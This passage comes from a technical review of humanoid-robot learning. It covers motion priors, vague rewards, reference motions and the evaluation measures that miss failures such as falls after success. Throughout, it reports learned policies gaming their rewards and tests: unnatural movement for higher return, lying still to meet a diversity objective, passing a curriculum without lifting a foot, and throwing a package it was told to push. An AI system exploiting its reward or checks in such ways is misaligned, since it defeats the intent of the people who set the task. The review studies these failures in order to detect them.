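The researchers compared this policy with TD3, trained from scratch on each of 45 reward tasks and 50 target poses. For the videos, they used the best-scoring of three TD3 runs per task. They showed 50 human raters matched pairs of videos, unlabeled and in random positions. Raters saw a short written description of the task or a picture of the target pose, and judged separately whether each robot had done the task. They also chose which robot looked more human-like, and could answer "both" or "neither".

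| Measure | TD3 | FB-CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, reward tasks | 249.7 | 151.7 |
| Measured success, target poses | 98% | 48% |
| Judged more human-like, reward tasks | 4% | 83% |
| Judged more human-like, target poses | 6% | 69% |

On the reward tasks, FB-CPR achieved 61% of TD3's return, yet the raters gave the two similar success rates. Most of TD3's extra return therefore came from behavior that the raters didn't count as doing the task better. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute the gap in naturalness to underspecified rewards.

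The result for target poses is less clear. The main text reports that TD3's success was 11% lower by the raters' judgment and FB-CPR's was 6% higher, which still left TD3 ahead, but the appendix shows FB-CPR ahead. Raters also sometimes found FB-CPR more human-like on tasks they thought it had failed, so a vote for naturalness is not evidence of success.

As in the Puppeteer study, a policy trained on human clips should win a vote on human likeness. Picking TD3's best-scoring run may also have favoured exploits, since runs can differ a lot in how they move. Asking about success separately was an improvement, because it showed that TD3's higher return didn't come with higher perceived success.

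Moving naturally doesn't explain the 39% gap in return. TD3 had trained only on the tasks, which FB-CPR had never trained on. A larger version of FB-CPR, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, averaged 179.9. Without the human motion recordings, the same algorithm scored 24.5 and couldn't stay standing.

They also tried METRA, a method that rewards a robot for learning behaviours that differ from one another. The humanoid learned to fall over and lie still in different positions, which satisfied the diversity objective. FB-CPR had an incentive to get up because its training used the recordings of human motion.

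### Deliberately vague rewards

Tirinzoni and colleagues then wrote rewards the way a person might describe a task in passing. For running, the reward was

r = 1 if v_x² + v_y² > 2, and 0 otherwise

where v_x and v_y are the horizontal speeds of the pelvis. Any speed above 1.41 m/s scores full marks, in any direction and any posture. For walking with the left hand up, the robot needed a speed between 1 and 1.22 m/s and a wrist above 1.2 metres. For standing with the right foot up, the reward was exp(−speed) as long as the torso was upright, the head was above 1.4 metres and the right ankle was above a set height, either 0.5 or 1.2 metres.

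TD3 behaved in ways the researchers call completely unnatural. FB-CPR ran forwards, probably because most people in the recordings do. It also raised its foot to different heights for the two standing rewards, although the higher position would have satisfied both.

The evidence for these tasks is a set of images without ratings. In a related test of nine tasks that combined moving forward with holding the arms at given heights, FB-CPR earned 74% of TD3's return, but raters judged it more natural in about 98% of ratings.

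FB-CPR can handle a vague reward because it doesn't optimise hard against it. It uses the formula for z to select a behaviour from a repertoire already shaped by training, without millions of further training steps in which a policy could find loopholes in the new reward. However, the formula always produces a z, even when no behaviour in the repertoire fits the reward.

### Beyond the recordings

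FB-CPR never reached any of the four lying poses, the three sitting poses, or the push-up and backward-crawl poses, all of which are near the ground. TD3 reached all of them every time, so the body was capable of them. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that their method struggles with behaviour far from the motion capture data. They had also removed clips of people interacting with objects, and the model can't handle objects or navigate.

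A target speed can also fall outside the range covered by the motion data. *AMP* trained a character to move at target speeds from 1 to 5 m/s. With walking, jogging and running clips, the character earned 0.90 of the maximum task return. With only walking clips, it earned 0.46 because it kept walking when it should have run. With only running clips, it earned 0.63 because it couldn't move slowly.

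Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that engineers should use a motion prior for some gaits and weaken or remove it for others. They trained five gaits for a 12-joint pair of robot legs with the reward

r = (1 − β) × α × style + β × task

and set α and β separately for each gait.

| Gait | α | β | Largest style reward per step | Estimated success |
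|---|---|---|---|---|
| walking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 95% |
| goose-stepping | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 97% |
| stair climbing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 85% |
| running | 0 | 1 | 0 | 96% |
| jumping | 0 | 1 | 0 | 83% |

They argue that walking, goose-stepping and stair climbing repeat a regular cycle close to the recorded one, so the prior speeds up learning and suppresses erratic movement. Running and jumping need large, explosive movements for which they had few recordings, and a discriminator would penalise the robot for making them. All five policies worked on the real robot without further training.

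The experiments support this less firmly than the abstract suggests. The main comparison is between goose-stepping with the prior and jumping without it, so both the gait and the prior differ. For running, Wu and colleagues say only that a strong prior would probably produce something like a fast walk.

*AMP* suggests a different explanation, because its character did break into a fast run when the clips included running. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) also keeps the prior for running, by training one discriminator on both walking and running and giving it the commanded speed. The data's coverage probably matters more than whether a gait is dynamic. Weakening the prior is sensible when suitable recordings are missing.

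Without the prior, the engineer also has to write more by hand. The jumping policy in Wu and colleagues' work follows a scripted sequence of squat, take-off, flight and landing. Its reward function also needed a penalty during the standing phase to stop the robot from earning the height reward with small hops.

### A reference the robot can't follow

Hand-written references can also respect every joint limit and still be unbalanced. Bora encountered this when teaching a simulated humanoid to stand on one leg. With the leg raised, the reference put the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, and a robot moving slowly topples over in that position.

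The robot could not follow the reference motion without falling. In that case, a tracking reward combined with a large penalty for falling favours the movement that stays closest to the reference, by the reward's measure, while keeping the robot upright. That movement need not include a lifted foot, and the robot kept both feet on the floor. Its tracking error, averaged over joints and time, was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, although the hip that should have raised the leg missed its target by 59 degrees.

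Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the exploration. Each changed the quantity it targeted, but none got the robot onto one leg once the exploration noise was off. This is because the reference lies outside F, and a new reward term can only change which movement in F counts as closest to it.

The repair was to tilt the supporting leg sideways at the hip, with an opposite tilt at the ankle to keep the sole flat. Each degree moved the centre of mass by about 0.95 cm, so closing the gap would take

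21/0.95 ≈ 22 degrees.

With the joint at 20 degrees, well inside its limit of 27, the centre of mass was 2 cm off. Replaying the repaired reference without a learned policy kept the foot clear of the ground throughout the movement.

The repair alone wasn't enough for learning. A policy that had to discover the tilt from the reward tilted the leg by only 1 to 3 degrees. Bora therefore added the reference directly to the joint commands:

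q* = q₀ + 0.5a + r(t)

Here q₀ is the normal joint angle, a is the policy's action and r(t) is the reference's offset at time t. When the action is zero, the robot follows the reference, so the policy only has to learn corrections.

This example covers one robot in one simulator, but the balance argument applies to any slow one-legged pose. Recorded clips are safer than hand-written ones because a person has performed them. A robot with a different build may be unable to perform the same motions, but it often can. *DeepMimic* copied human clips onto a simulated Atlas with almost four times the mass of its usual character. Policies trained on the lighter body failed completely on Atlas, but new policies trained on Atlas with the same clips learned to run and do a backflip.

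### When nobody has recorded the task

When no suitable recording exists for a task, an animator can create the reference motion, as *DeepMimic* did for a walking Tyrannosaurus and a dragon. Both characters tracked their animations almost perfectly, which shows that they could follow the animations but not that such animals would walk that way. Liu and Lau used gaits from a simple spring-legged walker as another substitute.

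A recording of a similar motion may also be enough if a task reward leads the character to adapt it. In *DeepMimic*, a character trained on a clip of someone landing on flat ground learned to jump down from a two-metre ledge, and another trained on a straight walk learned to follow a winding balance beam. The simulated Atlas learned to climb stairs from a clip of walking on flat ground, but its gait was awkward, and the researchers suspected that the clip was a poor match.

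*AMP* can combine movements from separate motion clips. Its character learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although each clip showed only walking or only punching. With added clips of people getting up, it also learned to tuck into a roll when it fell forwards, which none of the clips showed.

None of these methods suits a movement that only a robot can make, such as Atlas reversing itself by rotating its joints. A style reward would penalise it along with the flailing, since neither appears in any human recording. An engineer who wants the movement has to leave those joints out of the prior and write a reward for them. *FMP* makes this easier because its reward can apply to chosen parts of the body.

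### Tracking as the whole objective

Some controllers in 2026 are trained without a task reward during their main training stage. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026) train one policy to track a wide variety of human movement, on the theory that walking, carrying and gesturing are all whole-body movements to reproduce. Their data has more than 102 million frames at 50 per second, or nearly 570 hours. The reward consists of tracking terms, penalties and a survival term.

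The tracking terms can still leave out the robot's position in the room, as they did in some earlier controllers. Under such a reward, walking forward and marching on the spot can earn almost the same. Zeng and colleagues make the robot match the whole movement in fixed world coordinates, so a robot marching on the spot falls further behind with every step. Their policy's position errors were more than 82% lower than those of existing controllers when the commands used world coordinates, and more than 10% lower when the commands were relative to the robot.

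At deployment, the policy receives target positions for parts of the body. During training, a mask hides some of these targets in one of eight patterns, so a user can later leave some out. The policy fills in what is missing from what it has learned, much as FB-CPR does with a vague reward.

Training a controller to track human motion removes the incentive to roll or flail for speed, because the reward has no term for speed. But a tracking controller needs commands, and the risk of exploitation depends on where they come from. If a person supplies them by remote control, no algorithm is searching for loopholes. A motion generator that turns an instruction into a movement is also fairly safe if it has learned only from recordings, although it may choose the wrong movement. If a second policy chooses the commands to maximise a task reward, it can exploit whatever that reward omits.

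The tracker limits how the second policy can exploit the reward, though not completely. *AMP* warns that a high-level controller can send a low-level controller commands unlike any it received in training, which can produce unnatural movement. Puppeteer, which has this two-level design, mostly avoided the problem on its running and climbing tasks.

Even a perfect tracker of human motion would leave some reward flaws in place, because a natural movement can still be the wrong one for the task. A robot could lunge at the box or wait with the package just short of its target in an entirely human way, and HumanoidBench would still reward it.

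## Measures that detect what return and success rate miss

HumanoidBench's push task ends the episode when the box reaches its target, so neither the return nor the recording shows whether the robot falls over afterward. Suppose a robot delivers the box in eight seconds and would fall during the ninth if the episode continued. If the penalties for box and hand distance total 0.55 points per step, its return is about 780, which passes the threshold of 700. A robot that delivers the box in the same time with the same penalties, but would stay on its feet, also gets 780.

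A measure can detect this fall only if the recording continues until the robot falls. A stiff robot with its centre of mass a metre above the floor, leaning by one degree, takes about 1.7 seconds to topple. A test that requires the box to stay in place for one second, as BiGym 2.0's does, could end before the robot hits the floor. Five seconds would cover a simple topple and probably most stumbles. The comparison here assumes that all ten seconds were recorded.

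### Why benchmarks use a yes-or-no test

A success rate means the same thing whether a policy was trained on a reward, trained on human demonstrations or not trained at all. Its sampling error is also easy to calculate. The standard error of a rate p over n independent episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3 percentage points for a rate of 89% over 100 episodes.

*HumanoidMimicGen* needs a measure like this because its policies learn by imitation and have no reward to compare. It uses a planner to adapt one human demonstration of a task to 1,000 new layouts. Policies trained on this data succeeded in an average of 89% of episodes across the nine tasks, compared with 48% for policies trained on 100 human demonstrations and 33% for those trained on data from an extended version of an earlier generator.

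The success conditions concern objects, such as whether a box reaches a certain height or a shelving cart enters a marked zone. As described, none of the nine includes the robot's posture, so a robot that did the task and then fell could pass. The same kind of test also determines which generated demonstrations are kept and which of five saved policies is reported, so a flaw in it would affect both the training data and the result.

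Picking the best of five policies also raises the reported success rate, but by far too little to explain the gap between 89% and 33%. If all five had a true success rate of 50%, the best would score about 56% on average over 100 episodes.

An average over tasks discards more information. A legless version of the robot with a floating body averaged 90% success, almost the same as the walking robot. But its success rate was 53% on pushing the cart, compared with 100% for the walking robot, and 100% on moving a box to a shelf, compared with 53%.

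On the real robot, the researchers gave partial credit instead. In one task, lifting a box earned 0.5, walking to a cart 0.25 and placing the box on it 0.25. An average of 0.5 could come from a robot that lifts every box and never reaches the cart, or from one that completes half the trials and scores zero in the rest.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) also mainly scores whether the robot did the task, not how. Language models control a simulated Unitree G1, practising each of ten tasks five times before attempting it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model that did best, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and scored 71.0 out of 100. The difference is partial credit, averaging about 26 points per failed episode.

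A few success conditions limit how the robot completes a task. Its hands must be away from a box it has put on a shelf, so it can't pass by holding the box in place, and it may spill at most 5% of the water when it makes pour-over coffee. But the conditions for the reasoning, pick-and-place and assembly tasks don't cover falling. A robot that put the box on the shelf and then fell without touching the shelf would meet the stated condition.

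### Reaching the goal while ignoring the instruction

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, measured whether the robot succeeded separately from how it did the task. In each round of their method, RDA, a model that can interpret images looks for faults in the robot's movement, then a language model revises the reward. They compared RDA with Eureka, an earlier method that revises rewards using only numbers, such as the success rate and the average of each reward term. They observe that policies trained with such coarse feedback often reach the goal but follow the instruction poorly.

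The alignment score measures how well the robot follows a written instruction. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rated five videos of each policy four times each on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then rescaled the average to a maximum of 1. The tests covered 12 tabletop tasks and four from HumanoidBench (push, door, package and basketball).

| Source of the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
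|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Benchmark designers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the tabletop tasks, success and alignment give similar results. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka has slightly more success than RDA but much lower alignment. Its robot threw the package to the target, although the instruction was to stand behind the package, maintain contact and push.

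RDA's own policies began with a similar fault. On the package task, an early policy succeeded in every episode but had an alignment score of only 0.30, because the robot leaned its torso on the box to move it. Success had reached its maximum, so it could not guide any further improvement. The image model noticed the weak hand contact, and the language model changed the reward for moving the box to

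forward reward × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact).

If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right 0.1, their average is 0.5 but their minimum is 0.1, so pushing with one hand earns little under the minimum. Alignment rose to 0.68 over the later rounds. The new term may also have a loophole, because the code estimates contact from how close each hand is to the centre of the box's rear face. A robot could hold its hands near that point while pushing with its chest.

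The alignment figures deserve some caution. Lee and colleagues say they divided the ratings by 5, which makes 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet they report 0.08 for the benchmark's reward on the package task. Either they used a different scale or that number is wrong. They also wrote the humanoid instructions, since HumanoidBench has none. Their instruction for the package task asks the robot to push the package, so a robot that carefully carried it to the target would lose marks.

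RDA trains policies using one OpenAI model's judgments and tests them with another to reduce bias. The two models may still make the same mistakes, and the paper reports no human ratings to check them against. HumanoidBench episodes also end on success, so neither model's judgments would account for a robot falling afterwards.

### Averages can hide a fall

The simulator already calculates most of the physical quantities that would reveal the fall. Suppose the robot's pelvis is 1 metre above the floor when it stands and 0.2 metres when it lies down. Its average pelvis height over the ten seconds is about 0.88 metres, only 12% lower than for the robot that stayed up, but its minimum pelvis height is 80% lower.

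Average contact force doesn't detect the fall at all. If the robot starts and ends at rest and only the floor supports it, the average vertical force over a time T is

mg + m(v_end − v_start)/T = mg

where m is its mass, g is gravitational acceleration and v is vertical speed. This equals the robot's weight whether or not it fell. The peak force does reveal the impact, and so does a record of which body parts touched the floor.

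The robot that fell may even score better on energy use and joint speed, because it lies still while the other keeps adjusting its balance. These measures are better at detecting flailing, although average joint speed barely differed between the planner's lunge on the push task and a balanced push. The sequence of foot contacts can distinguish a walk from a two-footed hop, but telling a forward hop from a backward one also requires knowing which way the pelvis faces.

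### A skill that passed without lifting a foot

Bora found that averaging can also wrongly advance a curriculum, a training schedule that makes a task harder each time the policy passes a test. One such test required the tracking error, averaged over joints and time, to be below 0.25 radians. The humanoid that kept both feet on the floor when it should have stood on one leg passed with an average error of 0.06 to 0.07 radians, even though its hip was off by 1.03 radians (59 degrees).

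To see why, suppose the test averages over J joints and T time steps. One joint misses by e* for a fraction ρ of the steps, and every other error is at most ε. The errors then add up to at most ρTe* + JTε. Dividing by JT gives

average error ≤ ρe*/J + ε.

A test with threshold τ therefore passes every failure of this kind with

e* < J(τ − ε)/ρ.

Bora's test had ten joints and a threshold of 0.25, and the miss lasted for about 0.3 of the movement. If the other errors are at most 0.05 radians, the test passes any miss smaller than

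10 × (0.25 − 0.05)/0.3 ≈ 6.7 radians,

which is more than a full turn. No hip can miss by that much, so the test could never reject this failure. The actual miss added only 0.3 × 1.03/10 ≈ 0.03 radians to the average. A threshold low enough to catch it would also reject policies with small, harmless errors in every joint.

The robot passed every test for advancing through the curriculum, so the difficulty rose seven times, about as fast as the rules allowed. Bora points out that a test the robot always passes provides no information about its skill, and recommends recording how often the robot fails. Adding a rule against falling didn't help, because a robot with both feet on the floor is in no danger of falling.

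Bora's correction has two parts. The first replaces the average error with the peak error, which is the largest error at any moment in any joint the movement uses. The hip's error then counts as 1.03 radians, however many other joints do well. The second is a contact test, which requires the lifted foot to reach a minimum height and to carry less than 1 newton for a minimum fraction of the movement.

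Foot height alone was misleading. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to the policy's actions so that the robot explores. With this noise, the measured foot height was 61 to 69% of its target, but without it the policy didn't lift the foot at all. The noise had tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass while the foot still carried about 360 newtons. Bora therefore recommends testing without noise and counting height only when the foot carries almost no load.

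A contact test can also be too strict. One version required the foot to be in the air for half of the lifting phase, but in the reference movement, scaled to half size, the foot was in the air for only about 30% of it. Running the reference through the test before training would have revealed the problem.

When the robot falls after its push, a peak joint error might miss the fall if the robot lies on the floor with its joints in roughly the right positions, as the miming characters in *DeepMimic* did. A test for contact between the torso and the floor would detect the fall.

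### Pushing every robot at the same moment

Engineers often test balance by pushing many simulated robots and counting the falls. In Bora's first test, a 0.5 m/s push from one side knocked over 88% of the walking robots, while a 2.0 m/s push from the same side knocked over only 50%. (The figures are the sudden change in the robot's speed.)

The test started all the robots together and pushed them after the same delay, so they were all at nearly the same point in their stride. A weak push can topple a robot that is just shifting its weight, while a strong one may do less harm at another moment. Testing more robots this way makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the bias from pushing them all at the same point.

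Bora then pushed each robot at its own random time within a one-second window, which was longer than one gait cycle. The results now rose with the strength of the push.

| Push | Fell while walking | Fell while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

If the window spans a whole number of gait cycles, every point in the stride is equally likely. Otherwise some points get slightly more weight, and a longer window reduces the difference.

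A summary can still be misleading after this correction. Bora's software had reported the largest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, although 38% of the robots fell when pushed from another. A claim that a robot withstands pushes from every side has to be based on the direction in which it withstands the least force.

The arithmetic of averaging and the problem with synchronised pushes apply well beyond Bora's one simulated robot, but the size of the errors will vary between robots.

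### Distance from human movement

A comparison with recorded human movement can detect a strange gait even when the policy follows its commands well. *Predictive Style Matching* (2026) uses dynamic time warping, which aligns two movements by stretching or compressing one in time, then measures the difference between them. A policy trained without human data had an upper-body distance of 2.41 from the reference walk, against 0.31 for one trained with the paper's method. The two policies followed speed commands about equally well, so a score for speed alone would not have shown the difference.

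A third policy, trained to track the reference clip directly, had the smallest distance but fell far more often than the other two when pushed, especially from the side. Its low distance is unsurprising because it had trained on the clip used in the test.

*Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) avoids that overlap by keeping the human data out of the reward. It compares the simulated hip, knee and ankle angles with the human range over a full stride. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) compares human and robot walking at a range of speeds and combines several measurements into one index. An index is convenient for ranking robots, but it can hide one large fault among many small ones, as Bora's average did.

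A small distance doesn't guarantee that a movement is physically sound either. *T2MBench* (2026), a benchmark for movement generated from text, warns that models can score well on statistical measures while the feet slide, float or sink into the ground. The abstract of *HumanTracker* (2026), reproduced by the website Situational Intelligence, says that averaged pose errors often don't match what people see in videos and miss unstable support. The *HumanTracker* benchmark has about 153 hours of movement from 24 professional performers, including dancers and tennis coaches, and groups the recordings by the kinds of failure they expose.

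### Can people tell a robot from a human?

*Towards Motion Turing Test* (2026) measures how human a robot's movements look. It transfers every movement to the same digital body so that appearance doesn't give the robot away. The dataset has 1,000 sequences of 15 kinds of action, performed by 11 humanoid models and ten people. The robot movements come from both real machines and simulations. Thirty annotators scored human likeness from 0 to 5, and the robots still scored well below the humans, according to the summary site PaperNotes.

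This design answers the objection that people mark a robot down for looking like a machine. But it measures only human likeness, so a robot that tripped and fell the way a person does might score well.

Real human movement transferred to a robot isn't always rated as more humanlike than generated movement. In *ECHO-G* (2026), a paper on generating gestures to accompany speech, 45 people rated videos of a simulated G1 on a five-point scale. Each person completed nine trials, each with four unlabeled videos in random positions. Human gestures transferred to the robot averaged 2.67 for human likeness, while gestures generated by the paper's method averaged 3.45.

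Transferring the human gestures to the G1 may have spoiled them, since its joints and proportions differ from a person's. Either way, closeness to human data is a separate measure from how humanlike viewers judge a motion to be. The videos showed the robot's poses without simulating its physics, so it couldn't have lost its balance.

Automated judges cost less than human judges but can't yet safely replace them. PaperNotes reports that leading multimodal models, which accept images or video as well as text, failed to score human likeness accurately in the Motion Turing Test. The judge in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* was least accurate on high-scoring policies, where exploitation is most likely. RDA's image model did better, but its question was narrow, whether both hands were firmly on the box, and it was also given the reward values. A contact sensor in the simulator may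 be even more reliable for a check that specific.

### What to report

The table applies each measure to the robot that delivers the box and then falls.

| Measure | Does it reveal the fall? | What else it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return | no, about 780 either way | anything the formula omits |
| Success rate | no | how the robot did the task |
| Average energy or joint speed | no, may favour the fallen robot | a joint held at its limit |
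| Peak force and body contacts | yes | flailing, facing backwards |
| Lowest pelvis height | yes, but kneeling can look similar | flailing, hopping |
| Average distance from human motion | only weakly | a natural movement that fails the task |
| Human ratings | yes, if the clip continues | joint loads, energy use |
| Automated judge | probably, if the frames include it | fast movements between frames |

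No single measure is enough, but a short protocol could catch most of the failures described here without any further training.

1. Before training, write down what would make a successful episode unacceptable, such as a fall, a thrown box or a hard impact. Run a known good movement through the tests to check that it can pass.
2. Keep recording for at least five seconds after success. Report two figures, for example that the box arrived in 96 of 100 episodes and the robot was still standing five seconds later in 60.
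3. Test the policy without exploration noise and under fixed conditions. Push the robots at random times, including after they finish the task, and report the worst direction.
4. Give the highest or lowest value of each physical quantity next to its average, and list every body part that touched the floor.
5. Ask people outside the project whether the robot did the task and, separately, whether the way it moved was acceptable. Don't tell them which method produced a clip, and include randomly chosen clips as well as the best-scoring ones.
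6. Keep at least one measure out of the reward and out of the choice of which policy to report. Make that choice on one set of episodes and publish results from another.
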